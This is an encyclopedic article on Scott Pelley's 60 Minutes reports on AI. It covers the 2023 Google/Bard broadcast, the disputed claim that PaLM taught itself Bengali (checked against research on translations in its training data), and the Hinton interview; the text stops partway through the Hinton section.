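# Scott Pelley's 60 Minutes reports on AI risk

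## Scott Pelley and his April 2023 report on Google's AI

Scott Pelley (born 1957) is an American television journalist who worked for CBS News from 1989 until the network dismissed him in June 2026. He was its chief White House correspondent from 1997 to 1999, began reporting for *60 Minutes* in 2004, and anchored the *CBS Evening News* from 2011 to 2017. He reported from wars in Iraq, Afghanistan, Syria and Ukraine, and won a record 51 Emmy awards, according to the biography published with CBS News' *Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks of artificial intelligence*. Between 2023 and 2025 he made three widely seen reports on artificial intelligence (AI), which covered Google, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google's DeepMind.

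CBS has broadcast *60 Minutes* since 1968. An edition normally consists of three long reports, each introduced by its correspondent from a studio. Producers and editors combine taped interviews and other footage with the correspondent's narration. Viewers therefore hear Pelley ask questions that people answer on camera, but also make statements in narration that nobody on screen has to confirm.

Pelley had covered AI before, in a report on the investor Kai-Fu Lee. WDEF announced the report for Sunday 13 January 2019 in *Expert says AI will displace 40% of world's jobs*, and three days later BigDATAwire confirmed that it had aired in *AI to Displace 40% of World's Jobs, Predicts 'Oracle of AI'* (2019). Lee, a former Apple, Microsoft and Google executive, expected AI to change the world more than electricity had, and thought 40 percent of the world's jobs were "displaceable" within about 15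 years. He did not expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across the full range of mental tasks, for at least 30 years, "and possibly never". In his narration, as it appears in CBS News' *Facial and emotional recognition; how one man is advancing artificial intelligence*, Pelley warned of hype and described AI as "not as good as you hope and not as bad as you fear".

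### The opening and the Bard demonstration

*60 Minutes* aired Pelley's report on Google's AI in a double-length slot on 16 April 2023. OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT the previous November, Microsoft had linked its search engine to a chatbot in February, and Google had followed in March with its own, Bard. The CBS News transcript, *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, shows that everyone Pelley interviewed on air worked for Google or DeepMind. Critics of the company appear only as an unnamed group in the narration.

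Pelley began by suggesting that AI might transform civilization as fire, agriculture and electricity had. Prakash (2023) pointed out in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says that A.I. could be 'more profound'* that Pichai, Google's chief executive, had been making a similar comparison since 2018. Pelley went on to say that in 2023 "a machine taught itself how to speak to humans like a peer". His first question to Pichai was whether society was prepared for what was coming. Pichai said that institutions adapt more slowly than the technology moves, but that he was optimistic because people had started worrying about AI earlier in its life than about any other technology.

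In UTS's *Look! It writes bad poetry!*, Michael Davis, a research fellow at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), identified the first half of that answer as an old problem called the Collingridge dilemma. Named after the philosopher David Collingridge, it is the problem that a technology's harmful effects often show only once the technology is everywhere. Worrying early helps with this only if somebody acts before the technology spreads, and Google had already released Bard.

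Two Google executives, Sissie Hsiao and James Manyika, demonstrated Bard. The chatbot took five seconds to summarise the New Testament in 17 words and another four to translate the summary into Latin. Pelley then gave Bard a six-word story often attributed to Hemingway ("For sale. Baby shoes. Never worn.") and asked it to finish the story. Bard's continuation brought together a husband whose wife could not have children and a stranger mourning a lost pregnancy. "I am rarely speechless," Pelley said. "I don't know what to make of this." He asked for a version in verse, and in the narration he credited the poem with "breathtaking insight into the mystery of faith". *The AI Revolution*, a University of Georgia course blog, noted tears in his eyes at one point in the report.

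When Pelley asked how this was possible, Manyika asked him what comes after "peanut butter and". Pelley said "jelly". Manyika explained that Bard likewise predicts the most probable next words from everything it has learned, rather than searching for answers.

That is a fair summary of a language model, a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict the next word. The program is a neural network, which is software built of layers of simple connected units. During training, the network receives a passage and assigns a probability to every word (in practice, often a fragment of a word) that might come next. The training software compares those probabilities with the word that actually followed and slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections so that the right word would have scored higher. After a great many adjustments, "jelly" gets a high probability after "peanut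 butter and". To write, the program starts with the user's request, called a prompt, selects one of the likely next words, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text.

The peanut butter example makes the process look simpler than it is. The probabilities depend on all the preceding text, so a program that can continue a story about a childless couple well must have picked up patterns from many stories that people wrote about loss. This makes the short story less mysterious than the narration suggested, but no less of a technical achievement.

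In his narration, Pelley made much stronger claims than Manyika did. He called Bard "mostly self-taught". This is true in that nobody explained grammar to it, but engineers chose the task and the training method, and human authors supplied the text. Pelley also said that Bard "appeared to possess the sum of human knowledge" and that its microchips were more than 100,000 times faster than the human brain. The figure in CBS News' companion article, *The AI revolution*, is 100 times. CBS gave no basis for either number.

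The report was clearer about whether Bard had a mind. When someone asked Bard why it helps people, it replied, "because it makes me happy". Pelley told Manyika that Bard appeared to be thinking and making judgments, and asked him to confirm that it was not sentient. Manyika confirmed this without hedging, saying, "There's nobody there." He explained that the program had learned from novels and other writing in which people describe their feelings, so its output could resemble that writing.

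### Jobs, invented books and the decision to release

Pelley then moved from the short story to AI's effect on work. He said in the narration that Hemingway might write a better story, but Bard could write a million before Hemingway finished, and he asked viewers to imagine that level of automation across the economy. He suggested to Manyika that the technology could replace a lot of people. Manyika conceded that some occupations would decline, expected others to grow, and said the biggest effect would be on the content of jobs, with more than two-thirds set to "have their definitions change". Pichai named writers, accountants, architects and software engineers among those whose work AI would disrupt. He also gave a milder example of a radiologist who, in five to ten years, would have an AI assistant to sort the day's cases by urgency and point out things the doctor had missed. Pelley did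 not ask either man how many jobs might be lost, or ask Manyika how he had arrived at the two-thirds figure.

The best reporting in the broadcast was a check of five books that Bard had recommended. Manyika had asked Bard about inflation, and it had produced a short essay with a reading list. Days later the *60 Minutes* team looked the books up and found that none of them existed. Bard attributed one, *The Inflation Wars: A Modern History*, to Peter Temin. Daniel (2023), in *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says 'hallucination problems' still plague A.I. tech*, noted that Temin is a real MIT economist who studies inflation and has written over a dozen books on economics, but did not write this one. Bard made the error because it writes by predicting the next word. Such a title is highly probable next to such an author's name, and next-word prediction does not check whether probable text is true.

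The industry calls such false statements hallucinations. Pelley asked Pichai whether Google was getting many of them and whether the problem had a solution. Pichai answered that everyone in the field had the problem, nobody had solved it, and whether anyone could was "a matter of intense debate". Google's remedy at the time was a "Google it" button that sent users to ordinary search.

Pelley then asked how great a risk disinformation was. Pichai said that AI would make the problem much bigger, and gave the example of a video in which he or Pelley appeared to say something that neither had ever said. Asked whether Bard was safe for society, Pichai said he thought it was, given that Google had released it only "as an experiment in a limited way". He said the company was holding back more advanced versions for testing. Pelley then suggested a justification himself, asking whether Google was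 going slowly to give society time to "get used to it". Pichai said that was part of the reason, and that Google also wanted feedback from users and time to build better safeguards.

Pelley knew that competition was the obvious alternative explanation for the timing. He had told viewers that Microsoft had attacked Google's dominance in search and that a few Google employees had quit, some because they thought the company was moving too slowly and others because they thought it was moving too fast. But on air he did not ask Pichai whether Microsoft had pressured him into acting when he did. A blunter commercial question, whether Google had killed its own "cash cow", appears only in a separate online clip from CBS News, *60 Minutes asked Google CEO*.

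The toughest exchange followed a passage on skills that AI systems were not expected to have. The passage included the claim that a Google program had taught itself Bengali, which researchers soon disputed. Pichai said that people in the field call part of the technology a "black box" because they cannot always tell why a model gave a particular answer or got something wrong. Pelley objected that Google did not fully understand the system and asked, "And yet, you've turned it loose on society?" Pichai replied, "I don't think we fully understand how a human mind works either."

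That does not answer Pelley's question, which was why a company would release a product it did not understand. No company designs or releases human minds. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, made this objection within days and called the reply a "rhetorical sleight of hand." Her remarks appear in AIwire's *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of AI Chatbots* (2023). Pelley did not challenge the reply, at least in the version that aired.

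Pelley returned to the question of how Bard could write a short story about pain and redemption if it was only working out the next word. Pichai described two views, one that the algorithms repeat what they have seen online and another that they show new abilities to create, reason and plan. He did not choose between them and recommended "humility". He also said it was good that some of these systems were being released, because society could then begin to debate them. Pelley's narration placed Google "somewhere in the optimistic middle" between people who hope AI will save humanity and people who predict doom. No one from either camp appeared in the report to assess that description.

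### DeepMind in London

The second half of the report moved to DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, where two small humanoid robots were playing soccer. Pelley told viewers that humans "did not program these robots to play" and that they "learned the game by themselves", given only the objective of scoring. Raia Hadsell, DeepMind's vice president of research and robotics, said that in simulated team games the players at first all ran after the ball like six-year-olds, and later began to pass and block.

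DeepMind's researchers published their own account of the robots that month, *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues, 2023). They used reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts toward actions that earn more. They trained the program in a computer simulation, in two stages. First they trained one skill for getting up off the ground and another for scoring against an untrained opponent. Then they merged the two skills and had the combined program play against earlier copies of itself, before transferring it to the physical robots. They also used a small set of "shaping rewards", extra points for useful intermediate behaviour.

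The preparation was essential because when the researchers tried to teach the whole game at once, the program either rolled on the ground or learned to stand but never to score. The claim that the robots knew only the object of the game therefore leaves out much of what the engineers did. The claim that nobody scripted their moves is more accurate. In ten trials against an opponent standing with the ball, the robot first walked between the ball and its own goal, a defensive tactic that no one had programmed. It also walked 181 percent faster than a hand-written controller on the same hardware. Still, when the physical robot had to get up and score within ten seconds, it succeeded in only 29 of 50 attempts.

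Pelley asked what the practical use was, and Hadsell suggested mining, dangerous construction work and disaster recovery.

The narration and the interview also differed on AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. In the narration, Pelley said it "dreamed up" a chess strategy that no human had seen. He was more sceptical when he asked Hassabis, "But this is just a machine. How does it achieve creativity?" Hassabis explained that the program plays tens of millions of games against itself and so reaches parts of chess that human players and programmers have not explored. He said it starts in the morning with random moves, beats him by lunchtime, and is stronger than the world champion by evening.

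The report's strongest case for the benefits of AI was DeepMind's work on proteins, whose three-dimensional shapes help biologists understand what they do. Hassabis said that his team had spent four or five years building a system that could work out a structure in seconds, and that over the previous year it had covered all 200 million proteins known to science. He cited a rule of thumb from biologist friends that one structure takes a doctoral student five years in the laboratory, so all 200 million would take a billion years. DeepMind made the results public, and Hassabis listed uses in research on malaria vaccines, antibiotics and enzymes that digest plastic. However, DeepMind's program predicts structures rather than measuring them as a laboratory does, and its predictions vary in reliability. CBS used the word "predict" in its companion article, but on air both Pelley and Hassabis spoke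 of solving structures.

Pelley also asked Hassabis whether the pace of change would outstrip people's ability to adapt. "I don't think so," Hassabis said, calling humans "an infinitely adaptable species" who had adjusted to smartphones "effortlessly". Davis, in his UTS commentary, thought this a limited view of adaptation, given the social problems that came with smartphones and social media. Pelley did not point out that Pichai had answered nearly the same question differently at the start of the broadcast, when he spoke of institutions falling behind.

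Hassabis said that philosophers have not settled on a definition of consciousness. If it means something like self-awareness, he said, no AI had it yet, but one might someday.

### Regulation, treaties and alignment

The last part returned to California, where a Google robot fetched Pelley an apple. He said in narration over the scene that humans had "pulled the forbidden fruit of artificial knowledge" and were starting "the genesis of a new humanity". He asked Manyika whether such capable machines diminished people. Manyika thought they expanded what people could do, while raising "profound questions" about who people are and what they value.

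Pichai closed with proposals for governments, which Pelley summarised as rules on how the economy uses AI, legal penalties for people who abuse it, and international treaties on safety. Pichai also introduced the word *alignment*, which means making an AI system's aims and behaviour fit human values and intentions. He said this was why the work needed social scientists, ethicists and philosophers as well as engineers, and why it was "not for a company to decide". Davis observed that Google had not been completely supportive when the European Union published its draft AI Act in 2021. Pelley did not ask which rules Google would accept.

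Pelley did not ask what a badly aligned system might do, either. The only risks the report covered in any detail were false information, fake video, disrupted jobs and the speed of change. The possibility that AI could destroy humanity came up only in a passing reference to people who predict doom, although more than a thousand technologists and researchers had called in March for a six-month pause in developing AI tools. Pichai had discussed that possibility two weeks earlier on the *Hard Fork* podcast. Asked about it directly, he placed it within "a spectrum of possibilities", according to Fortune (2023).

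Pelley signed off by telling viewers that "100% human content" had gone into the report.

### Audience and first reaction

Herbert reported in *CBS, '60 Minutes' again get most weekly television viewership* that the episode averaged 7.376 million viewers. It was the only U.S. prime-time program that week to pass seven million. CBS reran the Google report on 9 July.

Newspaper coverage made Pichai seem more worried than the broadcast did, because much of it centred on words that are not in the broadcast transcript. Pelley had asked him what kept him up at night about AI, and CBS posted the answer as a separate clip, *Google CEO shares his concerns about AI*. Pichai said that the technology could be very harmful "if deployed wrongly", that it was moving fast, and that this did keep him awake. Bloomberg used the remark near the top of its story, *Google CEO Warns Against Rush to Deploy AI Without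 Oversight*. The Independent put it in a headline, *Google chief's ominous warning about AI's threat to humanity*, which overstated what he had said. The Guardian, in a report that Jagonews24 republished, added that when asked whether the world might need frameworks like those for nuclear arms, Pichai answered, "We would need that."

Business journalists were cooler about the report. Fordyce and Murray (2023), in *CEO Sundar Pichai uses Google's PR offensive to highlight Bard's flaws*, a Fortune newsletter, wrote that Google was "very worried" about its rivals and that the normally press-shy company had gone on a public relations offensive. They saw Pichai's frankness about Bard's faults as a tactic, an attempt to take the high road. The guest list and the generous access to laboratories on two continents fit that reading. But this does not make the admissions false, since the fabricated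 books were real evidence against the product and Pichai did not play them down.

Landymore, in *Google CEO Warns Earthlings to Brace for AI Impact*, called Pelley "credulous" and warned readers not to let Pichai's talk of society absolve Google of responsibility. The charge fits Pelley's narration better than his questions. He asked whether Bard was safe, whether it would put people out of work and why Google had released something it did not understand, and his team checked the reading list. But he seldom followed up, and some viewers picked up the language of self-taught machines. The next morning, in *CBS "60 Minutes" Interviews Google CEO Sundar Pichai on Artificial Intelligence!*, written for colleagues at the City University of New York, Picciano listed "robots that taught themselves to play soccer" among Google's achievements.

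## The claim that a Google program taught itself Bengali

The passage on Bengali took up only a few sentences of the April 2023 broadcast. According to the CBS News transcript, Pelley called "emergent properties" the most mysterious of the AI issues he had discussed and said that some AI systems were teaching themselves skills that nobody expected them to have. His example was a Google program that "adapted, on its own" after someone prompted it in the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know". Manyika then said that, with very little prompting in Bengali, "it can now translate all of Bengali". He added that Google now had a research effort to reach a thousand languages.

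*60 Minutes* repeated the claim when it posted part of the report on Twitter. It wrote that the program had spoken a foreign language "it was never trained to know" and called the behaviour "mysterious", as Fox News reported.

Manyika's claim was about how little prompting the program needed. Only Pelley and the Twitter post made the much stronger claim that the program had no training in the language. The Daily Beast wondered why Pichai had not challenged the claims, but the sentence about training was in Pelley's narration, which Pichai had probably not heard when he sat for the interview.

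The broadcast did not name the program either. A CBS spokesperson told The Daily Beast that it was PaLM, a language model that Google announced in 2022 and whose technology later went into Bard. Many people assumed it was Bard, because most of the report was about Bard. Analytics India Magazine's *Did Google Bard Really Learn Bengali On its Own?* made that mistake and also attributed Pelley's narration to Pichai.

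### The researchers' objections

Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, answered the Twitter post the next day. She had co-led the AI ethics team at Google, which dismissed her in 2021. Mitchell (2023) wrote that she had looked into what the claim could mean and that "it appears to be a lie". As evidence, she cited Google's paper on PaLM, which lists Bengali among the languages in the training data.

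BuzzFeed News reported, from the same paper, that Bengali made up 0.026 percent of the training data. The full training set had 780 billion tokens (words and word fragments), so that share is about 203 million tokens. The Daily Beast reported roughly 194 million. The two figures match if the percentage excludes computer code, which made up 5 percent of the data. Fox News printed 0.006 percent, or about 47 million tokens, which fits neither of the other figures and is probably an error.

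Mitchell also explained why the demonstration had looked so impressive. A prompt does not change a language model's connection strengths, as training does. But if the model has learned from Bengali text, a few lines of Bengali are enough to make more Bengali the likely continuation, and the model will, in Mitchell's words, "quite easily slide into what it knows of Bengali". She added that no AI can write well-formed sentences in a language it has never had access to.

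Emily Bender, the linguist who had objected to Pichai's comparison with the human mind, told BuzzFeed News that Manyika's phrase "all of Bengali" was an "unscoped, unsubstantiated claim", and asked on Twitter what it meant and how anyone had tested it. She also said that Manyika had ignored or hidden the Bengali in the training data. Bjarnason (2023), in *Google CEO peddles #AIhype on CBS 60 minutes*, quotes her blog post on the subject, which argued that a system's performance is bound to look surprising when its makers "create ignorance about the training data".

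Bender worried more about accountability. She argued that if executives persuade the public that a product has mysterious properties of its own, regulation becomes harder to write and responsibility shifts from the company to the machine. When Pichai recommended "humility" about what Bard could do, she replied that humility would mean not releasing "unscoped, untested systems", according to AIwire. The broadcast gives her argument some support. Pichai's remarks about the "black box" came straight after the Bengali example, so viewers heard about a real limit on engineers' understanding alongside a mystery that checking the training data would have resolved.

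Other critics blamed CBS. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, hoped that a journalist would review the segment as "a case study in how *not* to cover AI". Abeba Birhane, a senior fellow at Mozilla, called the interview irresponsible. Brian Merchant, a technology columnist at the Los Angeles Times, said that *60 Minutes* had not consulted any credible AI scholars or technology journalists. Merchant could not have known whom the producers called, but no such person appeared on air. Anyone who had read the PaLM paper could have caught the error.

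### Google's reply

Jason Post, a Google spokesperson, told BuzzFeed News that the company had never claimed PaLM wasn't trained in Bengali. He said Google had trained the model on "basic sentence completion" in many languages, including English and Bengali, but had not trained it to translate between languages, answer questions in a question-and-answer format, or translate information across languages while answering. PaLM had learned these "emergent capabilities on its own", Post said, "and that is an impressive achievement."

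This makes translation the surprising part, rather than knowledge of Bengali. The distinction is reasonable, since someone can grow up reading two languages without being taught to translate between them. But whether PaLM learned to translate "on its own" depends partly on whether its training data included translations, and Google had already made a definite statement about that.

Pichai (2022) had presented PaLM at Google's developer conference in May 2022. The demonstration prompt contained two example questions in Bengali, each with an answer in Bengali and in English. PaLM then correctly answered new questions in Bengali about the national song of Bangladesh and about popular pizza toppings in New York. Pichai said the first answer was not very surprising, because one would expect that content to exist in Bengali. He was impressed that PaLM had "never seen parallel sentences between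 Bengali and English", meaning sentences paired with their translations. Google's online transcript still included that statement in August 2026.

### Translations in PaLM's training data

The statement was wrong, and two of the three researchers who showed this worked at Google. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, published the month after the broadcast, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) searched PaLM's training data for text that mixed English with any of 44 other languages. They wanted to know whether the model could translate because of what they called incidental bilingualism, meaning bilingual text included in the training data unintentionally.

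The researchers first divided the data into passages of up to 2,048 tokens, each a complete document or part of one. A language-identification program labelled every token, and they counted a passage as bilingual if it had at least ten English tokens in a row and at least five in a row in another language. (For Chinese, Japanese and Korean they counted characters.) Next they split the bilingual passages into sentences. Another program converted each sentence into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for sentences with similar meanings, even in different languages. The researchers matched each sentence in the less common language with its closest counterpart in the other, kept the pairs that were close enough, and removed doubtful ones, such as those in which one sentence was more than twice as long as the other.

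The search found over 30 million translation pairs, including some for each of the 44 languages. Briakou and colleagues concluded that none of these languages was "truly zero-shot" for translation, meaning that PaLM's training data contained examples of translation for all of them. They counted 826,933 passages in Bengali alone and 64,012 that mixed Bengali with English. Of the mixed passages, 16,138 contained at least one translation, for a total of 43,046 translation pairs.

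The Bengali count is approximate. The researchers hand-checked only a sample of 100 English-French passages, finding errors in 5 percent, and they expected their tools to be less reliable for languages with less text online. But the search could not detect translations shorter than a sentence. Pichai's statement would be true only if all 43,046 pairs were mistakes, which is not credible.

Post's narrower claim is better supported. Google did not include the translations as lessons, and few looked like lessons. The researchers found only two cases where the English label "Bengali:" introduced a translation, compared with 415 for "French:".

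### How well PaLM translated Bengali

Briakou and colleagues also ran the kind of test Bender had asked about. They had PaLM translate 1,012 sentences from English Wikipedia that have human translations in all 44 languages. They scored translations into English with BLEU, which measures how many sequences of one to four words the output shares with the human translation and lowers the score if the output is too short. They scored translations out of English with chrF, which compares short sequences of characters and so gives partial credit for a word with the right stem and the wrong ending. Both scores run from 0 to 100, but they cannot be compared with each other.

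| Direction and measure | No examples, languages named in English | No examples, languages named in their own script | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali into English (BLEU) | 30.8 | 28.6 | 35.4 |
| English into Bengali (chrF) | 27.8 | 43.5 | 47.2 |

Manyika was therefore right that PaLM needed very little prompting. It could translate Bengali into English without any examples, and five examples added less than five points to its score. Five examples raised the English-to-Bengali score by almost 20 points, but most of that gain had little to do with learning Bengali. Without examples, PaLM answered in Bengali only 66.5 percent of the time when the prompt named the languages in English. Giving the name in Bengali script raised that figure to 99.5 percent and increased the score by nearly 16 points. This supports Margaret Mitchell's explanation that a prompt brings out abilities the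 model already has.

The claim about "all of Bengali" has weaker support. PaLM scored 47.2 BLEU when it translated the same sentences from French with five examples, about 12 points more than from Bengali. Wikipedia sentences are also a narrow sample of Bengali, which a quarter of a billion people speak and which includes dialects, slang and poetry.

### Taking the translations out

To find out how much the translations mattered, Briakou and colleagues trained much smaller versions of PaLM on a sample of its data, then trained them again without the passages that contained translations. PaLM has 540 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that include its connection strengths, while the smaller versions had 1 billion and 8 billion.

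Translations made up only 0.5 percent of the sample, but the smallest model depended on them heavily. Without them, its average score for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English, with no examples in the prompt, fell from 12.5 to 5.1 BLEU. The 8-billion-parameter model's score fell only from 24.0 to 22.2. Larger models seem to learn more from ordinary text in each language and rely less on translations. If that trend continues up to PaLM's size, PaLM could probably have translated Bengali fairly well without the 43,046 pairs. Nobody has tested this, because it would require retraining the full model.

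The researchers also removed nearly all the non-English text, which comes close to testing what Pelley described. The 8-billion-parameter model could still translate into English from some languages that use the Latin alphabet, perhaps because they share words with English and because some foreign text had slipped past the filters. It could not do so from languages in other scripts. Giving the model five examples in the prompt did not make up for the missing text. Its average score for translating from English into 11 languages, including Russian, Arabic and Korean, still fell from 26.5 to 4.9 chrF.

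Pelley's statement that the program "was not trained to know" Bengali was therefore false, and so was the version on Twitter. His phrase "on its own" was misleading rather than false. Nobody at Google gave PaLM the task of translating Bengali, but the company trained it on hundreds of thousands of Bengali passages, thousands of which included translations. Manyika's phrase "all of Bengali" exaggerated a real result.

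Some of the critics exaggerated too. The Daily Beast wrote that the program "didn't teach itself a new skill", but PaLM did learn to translate without anyone setting it that task, and the experiments with smaller models suggest that it did not learn only by copying translations. *60 Minutes* could have truthfully reported that engineers had trained a program to predict the next word in many languages, and that it turned out to be able to translate between them.

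### What "emergent" means

Pelley used "emergent" for skills that AI systems "weren't expected to have". The usual definition in the research literature comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022), which calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. The definition does not require that the relevant material be missing from the training data or that the model teach itself.

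Translation from Bengali may well qualify as emergent under the definition that Wei and colleagues proposed. For the group of 29 less common languages that includes Bengali, the average score for translation into English with five examples was 0.8 BLEU for the 1-billion-parameter model, 6.6 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 35.4 for PaLM. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers trained the two smaller models on much less text. But it shows how an ability can be emergent in this sense even when the training data is full of examples of it. Bender said that the term seemed to be "the respectable way of saying AGI". That is a fair complaint about the broadcast, where the word suggested a machine that could choose what to learn, but it does not apply to Wei and colleagues' definition.

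Researchers also disagree about that definition. Within weeks of the broadcast, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of the sudden jumps came from the choice of measure. If a test gives no credit for nearly right answers, steady improvement looks like no progress followed by a leap. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) described a continuing debate over whether such abilities are real or depend on the measure, the task and the course of training.

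Melanie Mitchell returned to the subject with David Krakauer and John Krakauer in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025). They prefer the stricter definition of emergence from the study of complex systems, where a property is emergent if a simpler, higher-level description can replace the details of a system's many parts. Temperature and pressure, for example, describe a gas without the details of its molecules. A surprising test score alone does not meet that standard.

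### No correction from CBS

CBS does not appear to have corrected the Bengali line. Its spokesperson told The Daily Beast which program the segment was about, but did not comment on the record to BuzzFeed News, and the network did not respond to Fox News. CBS News's companion article leaves out the Bengali story. In May 2024, more than a year after the broadcast, the line was still in the online transcript, above an editor's note in which CBS said it had edited the text "to accurately reflect the video".

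## The October 2023 interview with Geoffrey Hinton

Six months after the Google report, Pelley interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, who thought AI might one day take over from humanity. Hinton, a British computer scientist and cognitive psychologist, was then 75 and an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto. He had worked on neural networks since the 1970s and had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. VentureBeat reported that he quit Google in May 2023, after ten years there, so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI. Later that month, he headed a list of hundreds of experts who signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, according to Fortune (2023).

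Unlike Pichai and Manyika, Hinton had no product to defend. But he was the only person Pelley interviewed in the 13-minute report, so nobody on air disagreed with him.

### The opening questions

The interview opened the edition of 8 October 2023. Pelley first asked whether humanity knows what it is doing, and Hinton said no. According to the CBS News transcript, *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton*, he then said he believed that AI systems could understand and were intelligent. Asked whether they had experiences of their own and made decisions based on them, he replied, "In the same sense as people do, yes." He thought they probably lacked much self-awareness and so were not conscious in that sense, but that they would be in time. When Pelley asked whether human beings would then be "the second most intelligent beings on the planet," Hinton agreed.

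The exchange took less than a minute, and neither man defined any of the terms. Pelley also skipped a step when he said "and so", because a machine could become self-aware without being cleverer than people, or become cleverer without being self-aware.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised neural networks for decades, published the transcript with his own replies inserted. Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher in online education, responded to Marcus in *What was Gary Marcus thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, which includes both sets of replies. Marcus thought Hinton contradicted himself by saying that AI systems had experiences as people do but were not conscious. Downes took Hinton to mean only that experience arises in the same way in people and AI systems, through activity in a network, as it might in a fly. Pelley could have settled this by asking Hinton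 what he meant. He could also have mentioned that Manyika had said "There's nobody there" when talking to him about Bard in April.

The biographical part of the interview was warmer in tone. Hinton had wanted to simulate a neural network on a computer to study the brain, and his doctoral adviser told him to drop the idea before it ruined his career. His father, an authority on beetles, kept the family's papers in a box marked "Not insects." When Pelley asked when he had realised that he was right and nearly everyone else was wrong, Hinton said, "I always thought I was right." Marcus complained that many researchers still thought Hinton was claiming to be proved right too early, and that the report should have acknowledged them.

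### Soccer robots and backpropagation

To explain machine learning, Pelley returned to DeepMind's soccer robots, telling viewers that Hinton had no part in that project. He said the robots "were told to score" and had to work out how on their own. When a robot scores, he said, a message goes back down through the layers of the network saying "that pathway was right". In his account, correct connections get stronger, wrong ones get weaker, and "by trial and error, the machine teaches itself".

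This conflates two methods. The message that travels back through the layers is backpropagation, which Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams made widely known in 1986. Backpropagation starts from an error that the software can measure and calculates how much each connection contributed to it.

Suppose a tiny network has two connections in a row, with strengths of 0.5 and 2. It multiplies an input of 1 by both strengths and gives 1, when the right answer is 1.5. Raising the first strength by 0.01 would raise the output by 0.02, because the second connection doubles whatever reaches it, while raising the second strength by 0.01 would add only 0.005. The software therefore changes the first strength four times as much as the second. It might raise them to 0.6 and 2.025, for example, which would bring the output to 1.215. The software has to work backwards because the effect of an early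 connection depends on the later ones. In a large network, it does the same calculation for billions of connections at once, without trial and error.

A goal in soccer gives the software much less information, because it produces only a single number after hundreds of movements and does not show which of them helped. A program that learns from rewards must first use trial and error to estimate which movements led to more reward than expected. It can then use backpropagation to make those movements more likely.

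The difference matters because most of the report was about chatbots. They learn mostly by predicting the next word in a text, and the actual next word serves as the right answer. Developers use rewards later, when they train a chatbot to give answers that people prefer.

### Does predicting the next word require understanding?

In his main argument, Hinton responded to the claim that chatbots are mere auto-complete. He agreed that they only predict the next word, but said that "to predict the next word you have to understand the sentences".

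A sentence such as "The piano would not go through the door because the door was too" shows what he meant. The likely next word is "narrow", but if the second "door" becomes "piano", it is "wide". A program that had only counted which words appear near pianos and doors would have trouble getting both right. In WNYC Studios' *How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, Hinton explained that a language model converts each word into a long list of numbers that captures its similarities to other words, and that these lists then interact.

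Hinton had said that predicting the next word "really accurately" takes intelligence. Marcus called this argument false. He wrote that a program with a large enough database can do "a half decent job" by finding the most similar sentence and copying what came next, though he conceded that language models do more than look things up. His objection misses part of Hinton's claim, since a half-decent job falls short of the accuracy Hinton described.

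An experiment gives Hinton some support. *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, published in The Gradient, describes how researchers trained a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They found that the model had formed an internal representation of the state of the game, which they could read and alter. So training only on sequences can produce a model of what the sequences describe. The researchers declined to say whether this amounts to understanding. In *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer (2023) survey the arguments and find the research community in heated disagreement over that question.

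Marcus's better evidence was that chatbots had invented a vote that replaced the Speaker of the House, and could name Tom Cruise's mother but fail to identify her son. In *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument*, Marcus quotes Hinton's answer that such inventions are "exactly what people do". That explains the imaginary vote, since people also misremember things with confidence, but not the mother and son, because nobody who understands the word "mother" makes that mistake.

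### The house-painting riddle

"To prove it," Pelley said in the narration, Hinton showed him a test he had devised for GPT-4, the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT. In the test, the rooms in a house are white, blue or yellow, and yellow paint fades to white within a year. The owner wants every room white in two years. What should he do?

GPT-4 began answering within a second. It advised repainting the blue rooms and leaving the yellow ones, which would fade in time. It added that painting the yellow rooms white would waste resources and might leave the colour slightly off. Hinton said, "Oh! I didn't even think of that!"

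GPT-4 answered correctly, and it had probably not seen the riddle before, because Hinton had made it up. But one success shows only that a system can sometimes solve a problem of this kind. A proper test would use hundreds of versions with different colours, deadlines and fading times, and count the right answers. If yellow took three years to fade, for example, the yellow rooms would need painting too, and a program following the pattern of a familiar puzzle might miss that. Marcus accused Pelley and Hinton of confirmation bias for showing a success and none of the failures that other researchers had documented. Downes thought it more remarkable that the program got anything right.

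Hinton then said that in five years AI "may well be able to reason better than us". Less than two weeks later, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, took the opposite view in Business Insider's *You're wrongly conditioned by sci-fi to believe robots want to kill humans* (2023), saying that the models of the time could not plan and were "not capable of real reasoning". Hinton's forecast, which runs until 2028, has held up better. By late 2026, AI systems had already proved mathematical conjectures that people had failed to prove for decades.

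### Connections and design

Hinton also argued that AI systems may be better at learning than people. He said the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections, compared with 100 trillion in a human brain, yet a chatbot "knows far more than you do". He concluded that the chatbot had a better way of getting knowledge into its connections.

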